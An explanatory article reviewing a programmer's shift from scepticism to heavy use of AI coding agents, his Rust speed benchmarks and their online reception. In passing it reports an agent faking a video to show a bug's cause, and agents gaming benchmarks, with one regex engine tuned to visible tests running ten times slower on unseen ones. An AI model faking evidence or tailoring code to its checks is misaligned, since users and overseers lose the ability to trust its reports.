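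Woolf also argued that LLMs would survive even if OpenAI and every other provider collapsed and nobody trained a better model. Anyone could still use openly available models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, which he considered comparable to ChatGPT, and hosting companies such as Cerebras and Groq could make money on each request. On Hacker News, gcp123 doubted this, saying that running such models at scale was still too expensive for most uses. xandrius asked why it had to be at scale, since people could already run fairly large models on a laptop. Woolf's argument seems sound for jobs like sorting articles into categories, because a model that can do the job today could still do it after its maker went out of business.

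The quotation on Willison's blog begins just after the sentence that names Zitron. It includes Woolf's conclusion that LLMs are "a bell that can't be unrung", but leaves out the open models and hosting companies that were his main reason for thinking so.

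## Woolf's 2026 reversal on coding agents and how it was received

On 27 February 2026 Woolf urged anyone who had given up on coding agents before November 2025 to try them again. He had changed his mind gradually. After finishing gemimg, he asked several models to look for problems in its code, and they made some useful improvements. His colleagues were recommending GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the data-analysis notebooks it wrote for him were far too long. Copilot did better in November, when he wrote a specification for a feature that cuts a grid of generated pictures into separate files and Copilot built it. It mixed up rows and columns in places, but he thought it had saved him time even with the corrections.

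Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a few days before Thanksgiving. Woolf found the timing suspicious, since companies often use holidays to bury disappointing announcements. He had no plans for the holiday, so he tested the model.

### A scraper that printed its key

Woolf first prepared an AGENTS.md file, which a coding agent reads before it starts work. He had Opus 4.5 write a draft for Python and then added his own rules. For example, agents had to use polars instead of pandas and could never use emoji. Most of the rules covered how to write code rather than what to build. Whenever an agent did something he disliked, he added another rule.

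He also ignored Anthropic's examples of short, open-ended prompts. Instead, he wrote each request as a document, often a long one, and told the agent to implement it. After reviewing the result, he saved it to the project's history with a note naming the document behind it.

Woolf first tested a coding agent by asking it to write a program to collect data about every video on a YouTube channel. He had written one himself in 2021, so he could judge the code. He specified the channel, the documentation, the type of database and the library to use for web requests. The agent's program worked the first time, collected data on up to 20,000 videos, and was more robust than his own.

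The program also printed Woolf's API key, the secret string that identifies him to YouTube, on the screen. YouTube accepts the key as part of the web address of each request, so a program that logs those addresses also logs the key. Woolf's rules already required agents to store keys only in a private file, but they did not cover what a program prints. He added a rule and mostly blamed YouTube. The program had run without errors and returned the right data, so this was the kind of fault usrbinbash had warned about in May 2025.

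### Building, timing and checking

Woolf moved on to Rust, a language whose programs usually run much faster than Python ones and whose compiler prevents many memory errors. Python programs can call Rust code, so he could have the speed without giving up Python. The algorithm he most wanted to speed up was UMAP, which turns long lists of numbers, such as embeddings, into points on a map where similar items sit close together. His procedure had eight prompts, which come down to five steps:

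1. Build the package to a specification and write benchmarks with input sizes typical of real use.
2. Clean up the code, then list the algorithm's weaknesses in extreme cases, with a fix for each and an estimate of the gain.
3. Make every benchmark run in 60% of its previous time or less, and repeat until the times stop improving, without tailoring the code to the benchmark inputs. A second prompt demands the same again by tuning the code to the data and the processor.
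4. Make the package usable from Python and time it against an existing Python package.
5. Accuse the agent of possibly having cheated, and tell it to bring the outputs as close as it can to those of a trusted implementation.

Woolf then tried passing the code from one company's model to another's. He asked OpenAI's Codex to cut the running time to 60% of what it had been, then asked Opus to cut the new time to 60% again. Finally, he asked Opus to reduce any differences from the trusted implementation's output without slowing any benchmark by more than 5%.

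If each model cut the running time to exactly its 60% target, the code would take 36% of the original time (0.6 × 0.6), making it about 2.8 times as fast. Woolf described the 60% target as "1.4x faster", but it is about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). He found that Codex often made the code 1.5 to 2 times as fast and that Opus then improved it by more than that. Two of his smaller packages, for icons and word clouds, became six times as fast.

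The table gives his results on his own MacBook, without using its graphics processor.

| Agent-written program | Compared with | Speed relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | fast-umap (Rust) | 2–10× |
| UMAP | umap (Python) | 9–30× |
| HDBSCAN, which finds clusters | hdbscan (Rust) | 23–100× |
| HDBSCAN | hdbscan (Python) | 3–10× |
| Boosted decision trees, which make predictions | treeboost (Rust) | 1.1–1.5× |
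| Boosted decision trees | xgboost (Python) | 24–42× in training, 1–5× in predicting |
| nndex, which searches embeddings | numpy (Python) | 1–5× for single queries |

Woolf released only one of these programs, nndex, with the post because he thought the machine-learning algorithms needed more testing. He expected readers to doubt his figures and offered nndex as evidence. It does the same job as his *Magic* card search from 2025, and he reported that its results matched numpy's. nndex was faster than numpy only on macOS. Numpy was faster on Windows and Linux, where nndex could not yet use BLAS, a family of highly optimized arithmetic libraries that numpy relies on.

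A fivefold speedup would save less than a millisecond on the card search, too little for users to notice. It matters much more for UMAP, which can be very slow on large datasets.

### Whether faster code must be original

Woolf also used his results to answer the complaint that AI-generated code merely repeats what is on GitHub. He argued that if the code is faster than anything that exists, it "can't have been stolen and must be an original approach".

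The argument rules out only exact copying, since an exact copy of a program should run at the same speed as the original. Someone could copy a whole program, improve one slow loop and have the fastest version in existence, even though nearly all of it was copied. A program can also be faster because it combines techniques that earlier programs used separately.

Agents have already produced a speedup of this second kind. SkyPilot's *research driven agents*, a post by a cloud-software company, describes agents that read papers and competing projects before trying to speed up llama.cpp, a program for running language models. In about three hours, they made it generate text 15% faster on one type of processor and 5% faster on another. Their reading led them to an existing technique that merges several operations into one. The versions of llama.cpp for graphics processors already used it, but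 the version for ordinary processors didn't.

Woolf's own example is similar, since nndex only tied with numpy until he had Opus add support for BLAS. That is a normal use of a library, not theft, but part of the speed came from other people's work. He also compared his programs only with popular alternatives. To find out whether an agent had copied something, he would have to compare its code with existing implementations. The benchmarks do show that the agents produced something more useful than a plain copy of the packages he tested.

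### "Coding agents got good in November"

Willison linked to Woolf's article the day it came out, in a post with the same title, *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail* (Willison, 2026). He placed Woolf's article in a genre of "OK, coding agents got good in November" posts. He also quoted Woolf's frustration that anyone who called Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than the models of a few months earlier would sound like a promoter.

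Woolf had seen many similar stories on X and Hacker News. They are weak evidence individually, because people who noticed no change had less reason to write about it, and enthusiastic posts encouraged others to try the model. Nobody in this exchange measured an order-of-magnitude difference between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and Woolf's benchmarks compare programs rather than models.

Woolf's best evidence that the models had improved is an informal test he had repeated for years. He asked each new model for a Rust program that makes word clouds, pictures in which more frequent words appear larger. Even with his limited Rust, he could tell that the earlier models' programs were too incomplete to work. When he gave Opus 4.5 a long list of requirements, it produced a word cloud package that also ran in a web browser. Willison wrote that a throwaway remark in the post, probably this one, inspired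 him to ask Claude Code for a word cloud tool in Rust, which it built. Neither of them gave an older model the same prompt and tools for comparison, though earlier models had failed at the task.

Woolf also submitted the article to Hacker News, where his username is minimaxir (2026). Willison commented that it was his favourite of the genre so far, and said Woolf was rewriting scikit-learn, Python's standard machine-learning library, and making it "way faster". Woolf had started this project, called rustlearn, but hadn't released anything readers could test.

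### The model, the user or the file

The commenter ivraatiems said Claude usually wrote code as good, or nearly as good, as their own. Sceptical friends and colleagues had attributed this to poor skills, a bad codebase or luck. rudiksz replied that Claude doesn't generate "highly effective and usable code", and dismissed the claim outright, having seen what Claude could and couldn't do. Willison answered that anyone who couldn't get usable code from a modern Claude didn't know how to use it.

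Neither rudiksz nor Willison gave an example. rudiksz's denial is too broad, since Woolf had published several working programs that Claude wrote. But Willison blamed the user for every failure, so no failure could count against Claude. Another commenter, sarkarsh, more plausibly suggested that both sides were describing their experience accurately and that results vary enormously with the setup around the model.

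An agent can produce misleading work even for an experienced programmer. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, describes asking Codex in mid-2025 which change had introduced a bug. After some impossible answers, it named a plausible change and made a video in which the feature worked before that change and failed after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had faked the result in an artificial browser environment. This happened before November, so it doesn't contradict Willison's claim about modern Claude. But Luu caught the fake because he was suspicious of a convincing video, and no prompt would have replaced that suspicion.

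The commenter 7777777phil attributed Woolf's results to expertise and a detailed AGENTS.md, saying that "someone who knows Rust was steering it". Like Woolf in January 2025, the commenter thought that models drift towards the average without guidance, and linked to a post on Philipp Dubach's site. The commenter was wrong about Woolf's expertise, since Woolf describes himself as "not very proficient in Rust", but he did know what a correct UMAP result looks like and how to test software.

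His testing experience was especially useful for miditui, a program for composing music in a text-only terminal. Opus couldn't see the screen, and clicks often registered in the wrong place because the program didn't account for scrolling. Woolf found these errors by using the program and described them to Opus, which fixed them. He was less successful when an update to a physics library crashed another of his programs. He traced the fault to the library but didn't know the agent's code well enough to isolate it for a bug report.

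The evidence for AGENTS.md is harder to interpret. Woolf said he wouldn't be surprised if the file was the main difference between people who got good and bad results, and that it was very evident when he forgot to include it. Rezha Julio agreed in *the skeptic who got benchmaxxed*, after moving a home server with an agent called Cici. Julio wrote that the move worked because of the files describing the network, the folders and the usual ways of doing things, rather than because of the model.

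Julio's files contained facts that no model could have guessed, whereas Woolf's contained mostly preferences about style and tools. An agent may be unable to finish a job if it doesn't know where a folder is, but it can write a working program without knowing about the emoji ban. Julio's experience is therefore a good reason to give an agent background information, but it doesn't show that Woolf's rules made Opus more capable.

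Woolf changed the model, the rules and the kind of task at about the same time, so it's unclear from his account how much each one mattered. A better test would have been to give Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 the same tasks, with and without his rules file. The model probably made the largest difference, because many other people noticed the improvement in the same weeks without his file. His rules and testing helped him get more out of the model.

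### From avoiding agents to using up the quota

In May 2025 Woolf had worried about paying for agents without getting enough value from them, but by July 2026 he was worried about not using all he had paid for. He kept reaching the limits of OpenAI's $20-a-month Codex plan, so he moved to the $100 plan, which allowed five times as much use. He set phone reminders for each quota reset so that he could keep running prompts.

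OpenAI then reset everyone's weekly quota early six times in two weeks. A week's quota on his plan was worth about $25, and he usually had more than half of it left when a reset came, so he felt he had wasted $12 each time. He suspected OpenAI was trying to stop heavy users from trying competitors when their quota ran out.

Woolf thought OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol lived up to the hype, but he had to invent projects as an excuse to test it, so his heavy use is a poor measure of how much he needed the results. In February he had said he wasn't burning out and that the limits had given him a habit of coding for fun for an hour a day, but in July he admitted he might be burnt out and need a break.

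### Numerical targets and the risk of overfitting

On 21 September, Woolf (2026) published *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, a sequel to his "write better code" experiment. He reported total speedups of 2 to 20 times, depending on the type of program, and published his prompts and benchmark results. As in the earlier experiment, a vague request failed. When he told Opus 4.5 to continue until the code was as fast as it could be, it adjusted a few settings and stopped.

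He got much better results when he gave the agent a numeric target. The new prompt told it to time the original code, then make every benchmark at least 1.2 times as fast without altering the benchmarks. It also banned "unsafe" Rust, which bypasses some of the compiler's memory checks. An agent can check whether it has reached 1.2× more easily than whether code is as fast as possible. It often continued past the target. Even if it only just reached the target each time, four rounds would double the speed (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), and 17 would make the code more than 20 times as fast.

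In a Hacker News comment, Woolf, posting as minimaxir, shared a longer version of this prompt. In it, he warned the agent that traditional approaches would fail and encouraged it to invent new algorithms, which he said had produced further gains in projects he thought were finished. He also allowed accuracy or a similar measure to fall by up to 5%, even though the prompt's first sentence forbade any regressions. He acknowledged that the prompt had flaws, "but if it works it works".

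The 5% allowance could compound if he ran the prompt repeatedly, because each run measures a new baseline. After four runs, a program might have only 81% of its original accuracy (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81) without breaking the rule. The comparison with a trusted implementation in his February procedure would catch this.

A program can also become faster on a benchmark and slower on everything else. Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse* gives the example of a regular expression (regex) engine that an agent worked on for a month, with instructions not to tailor the code to the benchmark. The engine was 1.4 times as fast as Rust's standard regex package on a fairly comprehensive set of tests. When Luu tried it on tests the agent hadn't used, it was ten times slower, excluding some searches that took too long to finish.

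Luu used his own project rather than "point to someone's bad claim", and didn't single out Woolf. His result still bears on Woolf's figures, because Woolf also relied partly on telling agents not to game the benchmarks. Woolf's decision-tree program is the most doubtful case. In the first comparison, treeboost was four times as fast, so Woolf told Opus to make his program beat it on every benchmark. The program's later 1.1–1.5× lead was on tests the agent had been trying to win, and Woolf's February procedure didn't include a separate set that the agent never saw.

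nndex is probably less vulnerable. An exact search multiplies the same number of values whatever those values are, so its speed depends mainly on the size of the data. The work involved in clustering or building decision trees varies more with the data itself, so those programs need more varied tests.

Luu got better results by telling the agent that he would also judge it on tests it couldn't see. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, he described the resulting engine's performance on those tests as "ok-ish" and saw no particular reason to use it instead of a well-tested engine that beat it. But he agreed with Woolf's larger point that almost anyone could now try optimization that once required rare skills.

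The September post seems to have attracted much less discussion than the one in February. *Optimiser du code Rust en demandant à des agents LLM* (2026), an entry on the French developer site Human Coders News, summarized it in three sentences on 30 September. No response from Willison has turned up, and neither has a release of rustlearn. An older Rust library by Maciej Kula has the same name, and the software index ecosyste.ms dates that library's last update to June 2021. Woolf called the name an "extreme placeholder", so he may release his own library under a different one.
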